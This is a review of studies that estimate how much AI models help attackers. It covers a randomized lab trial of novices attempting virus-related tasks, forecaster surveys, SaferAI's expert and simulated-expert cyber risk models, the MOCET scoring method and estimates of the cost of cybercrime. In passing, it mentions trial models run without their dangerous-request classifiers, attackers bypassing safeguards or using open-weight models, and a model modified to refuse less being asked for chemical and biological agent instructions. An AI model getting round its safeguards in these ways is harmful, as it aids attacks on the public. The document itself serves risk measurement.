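*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial randomly divided 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. The internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but no AI. The AI group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally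 block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without a teacher.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The trial used adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

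| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The groups differed by only one person on the main measure, which is no evidence that AI helped or hindered. The AI group did better on cell culture, and its members succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was just short of statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059) and was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025).

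Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 intermediate steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead will reappear in later steps. But it suggests that AI helped people get started.

### The 1.4-fold estimate

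Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the measure they registered in advance. They estimate that AI access makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would reduce the chance of success by about a quarter. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

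The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though fewer people in the AI group completed all three. Because few people succeeded on the harder tasks, the model also uses results from the easier tasks, where many succeeded. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that AI's effect on easy tasks is informative about its effect on hard ones.

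The 1.42 uplift estimate should not be multiplied across the steps of an attack chain. Three steps at 1.42 each would give a combined uplift of 2.9, more than twice the estimate for the three core tasks together. One reason for the gap is that AI did not help equally at every step, and the AI group completed the DNA assembly task less often than the internet group.

The ratio of success rates with and without AI is also limited when a task is easy. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, so AI could have made success at most 1.8 times as likely on that task. The ratio could be far higher on a task that almost nobody completes without AI. Hong and colleagues conclude that their upper limit of 2.62 probably rules out larger effects. That is reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these, but the limit may not hold for much harder work.

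The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is more informative about large effects. By a standard method, the 95% interval for the difference on the main measure runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. Righetti's threshold for an "AI Lab Coach" is a gain of 10 points, which is above that range, so AI models of mid-2025 probably fell short of it. The comparison is loose, because his proposed trial differs in length, participants and virus.

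### Why a model that beat virologists helped novices so little

Hong and colleagues suggest that the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test suit experts. A virologist writes the question in precise terms and can spot a bad answer, while a novice may not know what to ask or may unknowingly follow wrong advice. In the trial, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

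Some laboratory skills may also be easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The participants may not have got the most out of the models, either. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More practice might not have helped much, though, because heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users.

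In a separate study without any laboratory work, Scale AI reports that non-experts with AI models did better than an internet-only group on nearly all of a set of written biology tasks, and better than experts on several. AI does seem to help novices find and use information, but they have difficulty turning the answer into something that works at the bench.

The trial could overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, they worked on each task separately, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and carry out the whole process, and AI may help more or less with that than it did in the trial. AI models have also improved since 2025, and people are becoming better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case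 estimate.

They also tested only novices. Trained scientists are better able to check an AI model's suggestions and ask useful follow-up questions, and people with PhDs account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. A result near zero for undergraduates therefore doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk from people who already have the skills.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial, each had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Righetti is a senior author of the trial and a co-author of the FRI survey, so the three main pieces of evidence on this question come from overlapping groups.

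### Who predicted the trial best

Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the main result before anyone knew it.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Nearly everyone overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. The superforecasters were the most accurate, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. With only 17 virologists, this difference could be partly chance, and it is not significant by the usual tests. However, the superforecasters had the lowest medians in more than 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues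 drew from the answers.

The virologists' error was mostly in overestimating how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. Their two medians imply that AI makes success 1.3 times as likely, which happens to match Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Experts who overestimate novices may still have a sensible view of how much AI adds, and a risk model needs both the novices' success rate and AI's effect on it.

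Forecasters made two errors in opposite directions within a year. They expected AI to take at least five more years to match virologists on the virology test, but it did so within months. They then expected AI to more than double novices' success in a laboratory, but the trial found no increase.

### How the risk forecasts moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

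The changes are small, and the evidence that the overall median fell is weak. Parry and colleagues give a first-round median of 0.3% in their text, but a footnote appears to put it at 0.2% for all 77 forecasters. The fall of 0.1 percentage points is no bigger than that discrepancy. The count of individual changes is better evidence that the trial made people somewhat less worried. The spread of answers narrowed, but the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial's result, and people can move towards the group's view without becoming more accurate.

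Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would react to a larger effect. In one scenario, a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. With this fivefold uplift, the median forecast of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These medians lie close to a straight line. The yearly risk would be about 0.2% if no novice succeeded, and would rise by about 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the novices' success rate.

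| Novices who succeed | 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

On this reading, only a third of the present risk depends on what novices can do in a laboratory. The rest comes from sources such as skilled attackers, state programmes and laboratory accidents, which the question also counted. Multiplying the third that depends on novices by five raises the total from 0.3% to 0.7%. Nobody knows whether the forecasters reasoned this way, but it would explain how a fivefold uplift could raise the risk only about twofold. It also helps to explain why AI raises the risk sevenfold in Righetti's model, which leaves out accidents and state programmes.

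The forecasters do not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the 2025 results, they gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2030 ranged from 8% to 15%. On the straight line above, an 11% success rate would mean a yearly risk of about 0.4%.

By October 2026, no research group appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. The 7% forecast therefore remains untested, and the only direct measurement of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory is for models more than a year old.

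## How is a test score turned into a probability of harm?

Because trials like Active Site's soon go out of date, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, starts from benchmark scores instead. Nobody has data linking those scores to attackers' success rates, so SaferAI asks specialists to imagine an attacker whose AI model has a given score and estimate how often that attacker would succeed.

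### A pilot with five puzzles

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* describes SaferAI's first attempt to turn test scores into probabilities, in a two-hour online workshop. The scenario, a criminal group attacking a large company, had six parts: the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, three steps that must succeed in turn, and the damage from a completed attack. SaferAI asked the experts to estimate only the second of the three steps, in which the group creates and installs malicious software, because that step depends on programming skill, which several benchmarks test.

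Cybench records a "first solve time" for each of its 40 puzzles, the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. SaferAI picked five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to give an answer, discuss it in small groups and revise it. They knew from the start that forecasters in another study had estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

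| AI model available to the group | Chance of success at this step | Expected harm if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 × baseline |
| Leading models at the time | 30% to 35% | 1.2 to 1.4 × baseline |
| A model that saturates Cybench | 40% to 65% | 1.6 to 2.6 × baseline |

The last column follows from the formula because total harm is proportional to the chance of success at each step. An AI model that helped only at this step could at most quadruple the harm, since the chance of success can't rise above 100%.

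The ranges come from very few people. SaferAI invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. It also discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question, so the figures for the hardest puzzles come from five to seven people. Their opinions differed widely.

The experts also assumed that the criminals could use all of the model's capabilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by running an open-weight model. If only half of the groups could do so, an increase from 25% to 35% would become an increase from 25% to 30% on average. SaferAI made the same assumption in its later cyber models, reasoning that determined attackers could still bypass 2025 safeguards.

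### Building a scenario

The full method, published in December 2025, has six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the baseline, pick indicators of AI ability, ask experts how the factors change with AI, and combine the answers. SaferAI took one scenario through all six steps with human experts. In that scenario, criminals copy and lock a small company's data, then demand payment.

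Murray and colleagues combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios, then cut these to nine with advice from cybersecurity specialists. They favoured attacks that have been common, dropped unrealistic ones and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of that last rule, the average uplift across the nine scenarios probably overstates the uplift across cybercrime as a whole. The attackers in the ransomware scenario are at the third of five skill levels, which run from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies.

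The second step divides each scenario into the factors of the formula. For the chance of success, SaferAI uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. An objective counts as a step in the chain only if failing at it would stop the attack. The ransomware scenario has ten factors for the experts to estimate.

Splitting a stage of an attack into narrower questions makes each one easier to answer and closer to benchmark tasks. But the modeller then has to specify how the attacker gets through the stage, and will miss some of the ways. An expert who estimates the whole stage can allow for those without listing them. Experts may also have different routes in mind when they answer questions about adjacent parts. In that case, the product of their probabilities may not match any attack that could happen.

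The modeller also has to decide whether an attacker with alternative methods can try more than one. Suppose one method works 30% of the time and another, independent of it, works 20% of the time. An attacker who can try both succeeds 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 44% of the time, compared with at most 30% for an attacker who can try only one. That gap of at least 14 percentage points is larger than the gain the pilot's experts expected from the AI models of their day.

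SaferAI's baseline data mostly date from before criminals used AI widely. Attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet, so there is little data on how often each step succeeds. A specialist reviews each finished model. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would catch mistakes by sending one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one specialist, and a reviewer who starts from somebody else's estimates may still accept smaller errors.

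The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurements, such as benchmark scores, that modellers use to estimate the quantities in a risk model. Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks for their nine risk models and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They wanted benchmarks on which the best AI models still scored well below the maximum, and whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them.

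Each factor was then matched to one of these two benchmarks. The match is reasonable for steps that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. It is much looser for deceiving employees, which neither benchmark tests, and for the number of attackers and the size of the damage.

### The question that experts answer

Each expert in effect estimates how often a particular kind of attacker, with full use of an AI model, would succeed at a particular step of an attack. The expert assumes that a given task is the hardest the model solves reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten, and that the model solves every easier task and usually fails at harder ones. Murray and colleagues encourage the experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, rather than focus on the specific skill the task requires.

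Real AI models don't fit this description neatly, because they sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one. In late 2025 the best results that SaferAI used were 55% on Cybench (22 of 40 tasks) and 12.5% on BountyBench (5 of 40). To estimate the risk from AI at that time, Murray and colleagues had to pick one task on each benchmark to represent the state of the art, so the experts' estimates apply to an approximation of a model's score.

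With ten factors and five levels of ability, an expert gives 50 answers in each round. Each answer has four numbers (a best guess, the two ends of a range and a confidence level), for a total of 200. To limit the work, SaferAI doesn't ask how AI affects steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without it. AI could raise the chance of success at such a step by a factor of 1.18 at most. The omission matters more in chains with several of these steps, since AI's effect on three of them could raise the chance of a successful attack by a factor of up to 1.6.

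### From answers to a total

Murray and colleagues turn every answer into a probability distribution. They represent chances of success with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%. Suppose an expert's best guess is 35% and she is 80% sure that the true value lies between 25% and 50%. The fitted curve peaks at 35%, but its average is about 36% because it stretches further to the right.

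Numbers of attackers and sums of money have no natural upper limit. For these, the method uses a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a likeliest value *m* and a highest value *b*, and whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If the fitted values are 100, 200 and 900 attackers, the distribution's mean is 300, well above its most likely value of 200. Murray and colleagues treat an expert's best guess as the most likely value, because studies have found that people tend to report it when asked for one number. Multiplying the best guesses together would therefore usually understate the expected harm.

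A single failure ends the attack, so the experts estimate each step's probability of success assuming the previous step worked.

Each draw of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and takes the value of every factor from that expert's distributions. This preserves the fact that some experts are more worried than others at every step, which affects the result. Suppose one expert puts both steps of an attack at 20% and another puts both at 60%. Their overall probabilities are 4% and 36%, which average 20%. Averaging each step first would give 40% × 40%, or 16%. With three steps, the gap widens to 11% against 6%.

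This way of pooling gives every expert equal weight, so one outlier can dominate the mean. If eight experts expected $10 million of harm and a ninth expected $500 million, the median would be $10 million and the mean $64 million. The results for the ransomware scenario look similarly skewed, with a mean higher than at least three quarters of the simulated totals.

### Where the nine experts disagreed

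SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. They completed two rounds of estimates, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

The estimates of AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than the estimates of its effect on the chances of success. The spread in the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable, while the spread for the chances of success stayed about the same.

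Part of the experts' disagreement is arithmetic, as Murray and colleagues point out. A probability that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, but the number of attackers has no such limit, so one expert can expect twice as many and another fifty times as many. Some of the disagreement is probably real, though. The number of criminals who take up ransomware depends on profits, policing and their other options, and a score on a hacking puzzle is poor evidence about any of these. The experts therefore had the least guidance on the factors where their answers could differ the most.

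Murray and colleagues also checked how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to doubt it and should give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the estimates were from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts barely adjusted for disagreement. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, since the group's average could be wrong.

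Some estimates had simpler problems. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently made without considering the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Uplift rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. Experts may have found real software flaws more informative than competition puzzles, or the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

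### Simulated experts

Modelling one scenario with a human panel cost SaferAI about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It prompted the model to answer as one of five invented cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The model had to analyse the benchmark task, then work out how an AI able to solve it could help an attacker, and then give an estimate and a range. A human specialist checked all the uplift estimates for implausible values.

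SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared with those of the nine human experts. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower values, by as much as 70%, for the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage per attack. They also estimated much less uplift in total harm, in some cases less than a tenth of what the human experts expected.

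The totals differ by more than any single factor does because the differences multiply. If three factors are each 50% lower, the total is 1/8 as large, and if each is 70% lower, the total is about 1/37 as large. Close agreement on the probabilities is therefore weak support for using simulated experts to estimate total harm.

Nobody knows which set of estimates is nearer the truth. The simulated experts gave a sensible reason for their scepticism, which is that solving every puzzle in a competition doesn't make an AI model good at real attacks. But some of their behaviour suggests that they are a poor replacement for a panel:

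- Their estimates varied less than those of the human experts, possibly because one language model was playing all five parts.
- They sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt stated that the imagined AI could do both.
- A second round of estimates did not improve the results, whereas discussion usually helps human panels.

The simulated experts' ranges cause a further problem because the baseline came from other sources. In the earlier example, the baseline had a low estimate of 100 attackers, a most likely number of 200 and a high estimate of 900, with a mean of 300. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI would raise the most likely number to 210, but gives a narrow range of 150 to 300. The mean is then 215, so the expected number of attackers falls by more than a quarter even though the best guess has risen.

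Murray and colleagues think this is one reason why two of their nine scenarios appear less harmful with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The simulated experts also argued that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. The same effect could hide some uplift in the other scenarios that relied on simulated experts. Using the same estimators for both the baseline and the AI estimates would remove much of the problem.

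SaferAI reports that its simulated experts gave consistent estimates, which differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of similar skills. This consistency is useful for ranking scenarios, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate.

### Scoring what a model writes

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, score an AI model's own output instead of using the panel. They asked a small open-weight model, modified to refuse fewer requests, for instructions relating to several chemical and biological agents. For each agent, they estimated the chance that each step in the model's answer was right, multiplied these chances together, and multiplied the result by the average number of casualties in past attacks with that agent.

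Kim and Potluri estimate the chance of success at a step using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The software finds the 20 most similar items in a collection with known results, drawn from sources such as benchmarks, and uses their success rate as the estimate. Kim and Potluri checked that this method gives higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones on general knowledge and science tests.

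| | Anthrax | Sarin |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that every step is right | 1.18% | 0.82% |
| Average casualties in past attacks | 49.6 | 2,315 |
| Expected casualties per incident | 0.58 | 18.94 |
| Expected casualties per year, at 30 incidents | 17.50 | 568.17 |
| Chance of success according to two human raters | 16.5% | 0.5% |

The method is automatic and costs little to run, so a developer could use it to compare versions of a model or to check whether a safeguard lowers the score. The yearly totals are much harder to defend because they assume that 30 people a year would attempt an attack with one of these agents. That figure is the number of mass murders in 2017, taken from FBI data on shootings, but the database that Righetti used has 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents over about three decades.

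Kim and Potluri suggest comparing the yearly score with the 44,534 deaths from motor vehicle accidents in the US, but their casualties include the injured as well as the dead. The past sarin attacks they count killed about 375 people each on average. Counting only deaths would reduce the yearly score for sarin from 568 to about 92.

Two raters with PhD-level training put the chance of success for anthrax fourteen times higher than the automatic method did. Kim and Potluri describe the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but here it differs from the human rating by more than a factor of ten. They also calculate that a 10% deviation in the step probabilities changes the final score by about 1%. That holds when the deviations cancel out around a correct average. If the automatic method rated every step of a ten-step process 10% too high, the final score would be 2.6 times the correct value.

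The method also assumes that correct instructions are enough for the attacker to succeed, and that the attacker asks once and can't check the answer. The Active Site trial showed how much can go wrong between a good answer and a result in the laboratory. MOCET measures what might happen if someone followed the model's instructions, but it doesn't subtract a baseline of what the same person could have done with a search engine, so its scores are not estimates of uplift.

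### Would it be better to ask for the total?

When SaferAI summarised its cyber work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter questioned the approach of breaking risk into parts. He suspected that experts would give better answers if they estimated yearly damage directly from a full description of an AI model. He argued that benchmark scores are poor evidence about the impact of a very capable model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

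His main concern was that the multiplication leaves out how attackers and defenders react. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will attempt it, and if companies lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and keep defences fixed. An expert who estimates the total can take these reactions into account, even if they can't say exactly how.

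These reactions can greatly raise or lower the result. In the invented example that introduced the formula, more attempts and a higher success rate raised yearly harm from $20 million to $45 million. If defenders then brought the success rate back down to 2%, the harm would be $30 million. If the higher success rate instead attracted another 500 attempts, the harm would be $60 million.

Jakub Krys, a co-author of the cyber report, replied that experts had told SaferAI they found narrow questions easier, and that it was easier to reach a consensus on them. He cited research from 1988 to 1996 which found that breaking a question into parts improves people's estimates, but he accepted that it might not apply to this kind of model and that the gains might be lost when the parts are multiplied together.

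The commenter didn't think consensus was a good argument. The commenter reasoned that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model that uses only their answers about the steps would hide that disagreement behind its designers' assumptions. Krys answered that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help separate this from real disagreement about the risk.

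Both points have some support in the biological forecasts. Parry and colleagues asked for a total, and the answers varied widely, with no breakdown to show why. Righetti let his reviewers override the total that followed from their own estimates, which keeps the breakdown and lets experts correct for what it misses.

The choice also depends on what the estimate is for. Deciding whether to release an AI model mainly requires a good total, but deciding which defences to strengthen requires knowing where in the chain AI helps most, which a single total can't show. Krys agreed that the fixed structure was probably the method's biggest drawback. SaferAI could add links between factors, such as one between profits and the number of attackers, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link.

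Krys said that SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed ones, but had not yet had the time or money. If the same experts gave very different answers to the two questions, SaferAI would have reason to check whether something was missing from the chain.

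## How much could AI add to the losses from cybercrime?

An AI system that raised the cost of cybercrime by 10% would add $5 billion a year if cybercrime otherwise cost $50 billion, and $1 trillion if it otherwise cost $10 trillion. Published estimates of the cost range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti assessed 27 of them in GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* and arrived at about $500 billion a year, the figure that Anterola and colleagues use.

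### What the $500 billion covers

Many of the best-known estimates come from companies that sell security products and so have a commercial reason to prefer large numbers. GovAI instead built its own total from three independent sources.

| Component | Cost a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Direct losses of individuals | $200 billion | US academic survey of victims, scaled up to the world |
| Losses and response costs of businesses | $200 billion | UK government survey of businesses, scaled up to the world |
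| Additional spending on defence | $100 billion | Worldwide cybersecurity spending |
| Total | $500 billion (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) | |

Victim surveys of large samples of people or firms can capture losses that nobody reported to the police. The FBI's yearly total for internet crime covers only the complaints the agency receives, so it is a lower bound even for the US and of little use for estimating losses elsewhere.

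Each survey comes from a single rich country, and GovAI scales the results to other countries by the size of their economies. This works if criminals take about the same share of output everywhere. If they prefer victims in rich, English-speaking countries, the total is too high.

GovAI's total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations and harm to national security, which are harder to measure. It includes spending on defence, which complicates comparisons over time. If fear of AI led companies to spend more on security and the spending worked, the total could rise even though criminals stole no more than before.

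The $500 billion is also a figure for cybercrime today, when some criminals already use AI, so it is not quite the AI-free baseline required for the risk models. Multiplying it by an estimate of AI's full effect would count some of that effect twice.

### What a 20% rise would mean

Several AI companies treat $100 billion of damage as a threshold for adding safeguards. GovAI notes that a 20% rise in cybercrime would reach it, and that criminals could cause such a rise by using their existing methods more efficiently.

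The percentage increase needed to add $100 billion depends heavily on the baseline. Cybercrime costs would have to double at the bottom of GovAI's interval, while a 10% rise would be enough at the top. If AI raised only the losses and response costs, which come to $400 billion, and not defence spending, they would have to grow by 25%.

Nobody could reliably observe a change of this size. GovAI points to under-reporting, changing definitions of crime and inconsistent measurement, and concludes that even estimates made after the fact will be uncertain. In data that SaferAI collected for its cyber models, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. The figures come from the security company Sophos, which surveys businesses about their worst ransomware attack of the year. A drop that large would hide a 20% increase due to AI.

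AI also helps defenders, and GovAI thinks it could reduce cybercrime overall. Settling that question would take data on how quickly attackers and defenders adopt AI, including defenders with small security budgets, such as hospitals and local governments.

### Nine attackers and their targets

SaferAI's nine models instead estimate AI's effect for one kind of attacker and target at a time. The "late-2025 AI" in the last column is SaferAI's approximation of the best models in October 2025.

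| Attacker | Target | Aim | Yearly harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Smaller firms and regional banks | Divert invoice payments | Up, the largest rise of the nine |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Steal data and demand money | Up, with more attacks but no higher success rate |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized companies | Steal login details and sell them | Up |
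| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Knock services offline | Up |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Small and medium-sized companies | Ransomware | Up |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Large companies | Ransomware | Down |
| Institution with leading cyber abilities | Regional electricity utility | Cause power cuts | Up |
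| Institution with leading cyber abilities | Electricity utility in several US states | Cause power cuts | Up |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Aerospace and weapons contractor | Steal designs | Down |

Harm rises in seven of SaferAI's nine risk models. SaferAI used a language model in place of human experts to estimate how much attackers gain from AI. The estimates were highest for amateurs, and the reason given was that current AI can already write personalized emails and gather information about the recipients. Beyond that case, SaferAI found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the gain from AI.

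The two decreases come partly from the simulated experts' narrow ranges and partly from their view that AI can hinder skilled attackers. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the chance of success rose, but the simulated experts' doubts about the size of ransoms lowered the total.

SaferAI also modelled an AI that solves nearly all the tasks in Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated that total harm would be higher than with late-2025 AI. For the larger electricity utility, the simulated experts judged that 2025 AI could not help with sophisticated software flaws but that the more capable AI probably could.

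All nine targets are organisations. Individuals bear $200 billion of the $500 billion cost that GovAI measured, so the models leave out the victims of 40% of it. AI's skill at writing convincing messages, which produced the largest rise among the nine, would presumably also help with fraud against individuals.

### Ransomware against small companies, step by step

SaferAI gives the full calculation for one scenario, ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives losses of $102 million a year.

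Recovery, including lost business and staff time, costs about $650,000. The ransom averages $165,000 per victim, because SaferAI assumes that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. Recovery is therefore four fifths of the total damage, so an AI that only made criminals better negotiators could affect little more than the remaining fifth.

Sources disagree about these inputs. Two companies that track ransom payments report that about 30% of victims pay, while Sophos found that 56% had paid and got their data back. Its survey may give higher figures because it asks about each company's worst attack. Estimates of the average payment across all companies ranged from about $550,000 to $2.7 million. SaferAI tested its baseline by scaling up the groups' takings to cover all ransomware attackers, which gave about $600 million a year in ransoms. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813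 million in 2024, so the size of the baseline is at least plausible.

The next table puts SaferAI's baseline beside the most likely values from its simulated experts.

| Factor | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
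| Harm a year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

Each chance of success with AI is the product of the most likely values for nine steps. The last row multiplies the four factors, as SaferAI did for its baseline, which comes to $102 million because SaferAI rounded the damage down. On this calculation, late-2025 AI multiplies the harm by about 2.5, and an AI that saturates the benchmarks by about 5.7.

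SaferAI's own simulation gives lower totals for the same answers because it includes the experts' full ranges as well as their most likely values. It puts the most likely harm at $103 million with late-2025 AI (90% interval $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million at saturation ($30 million to $2.9 billion). The difference between the two AI levels is small compared with the uncertainty about either. The $103 million isn't directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, which SaferAI calculated by multiplying single values, so their closeness doesn't show that AI adds nothing.

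The nine human experts expected AI to raise the total far more, and a few very high answers affected their average more as the imagined AI grew more capable.

Even the larger increase in the table, $486 million a year, is about 0.1% of GovAI's $500 billion baseline. The scenario covers ten of the roughly 200 criminal groups of this type, attacking one size of company in one way. Applying its multiplier to the whole baseline would assume that AI helps with every cybercrime as much as with this one, but SaferAI chose its scenarios partly because it expected AI to matter in them. SaferAI says that assessing total cyber risk would require many more models.

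### More attacks, better attacks or bigger victims

SaferAI separates three kinds of uplift, including efficacy and volume. Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI (attackers multiplied by attempts each) divided by the number without it. In the small-company scenario, late-2025 AI gives an efficacy uplift of about 1.7 and a volume uplift of 1.3, based on the values in the table. Both are about 2.2 at saturation.

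A company that faces twice as many attacks of the same quality needs more staff to handle alerts, but one that faces better attacks may need different defences.

Target uplift is how far AI lets attackers move from small victims to larger and better defended ones. SaferAI has no formula for it, so it compared the paired scenarios. AI brought more groups into ransomware against small companies but hardly any into attacks on large ones. For electricity utilities, the number of attackers choosing large targets grew relative to the number choosing small ones, especially at the higher AI level, but successful attacks on large utilities increased less. The evidence for target uplift is therefore weak. The method is also poorly suited to finding it, because it multiplies a baseline, and the baseline is zero for any type of attack that nobody attempts today.

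To divide the total rise among attackers, attempts, success and damage, SaferAI uses logarithms. This avoids the leftover that appears when two factors grow together, as in the invented example where $5 million of the added harm belonged to attempts and success jointly. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its own growth, divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the factors. If attempts and success both grow by half, each gets 50%. (If a factor falls, SaferAI gives it a negative share and uses absolute values in the sum.)

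Applied to the figures for small-company ransomware, the rule gives these shares:

| Source of the rise | Late-2025 AI | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| More criminal groups | 20% | 33% |
| More attacks per group | 8% | 13% |
| Higher chance of success | 59% | 45% |
| Larger damage | 13% | 9% |

SaferAI's published shares use the mean of each factor, so they can differ from these. A share also doesn't measure the size of the rise, so half of a small increase may matter less than a tenth of a large one.

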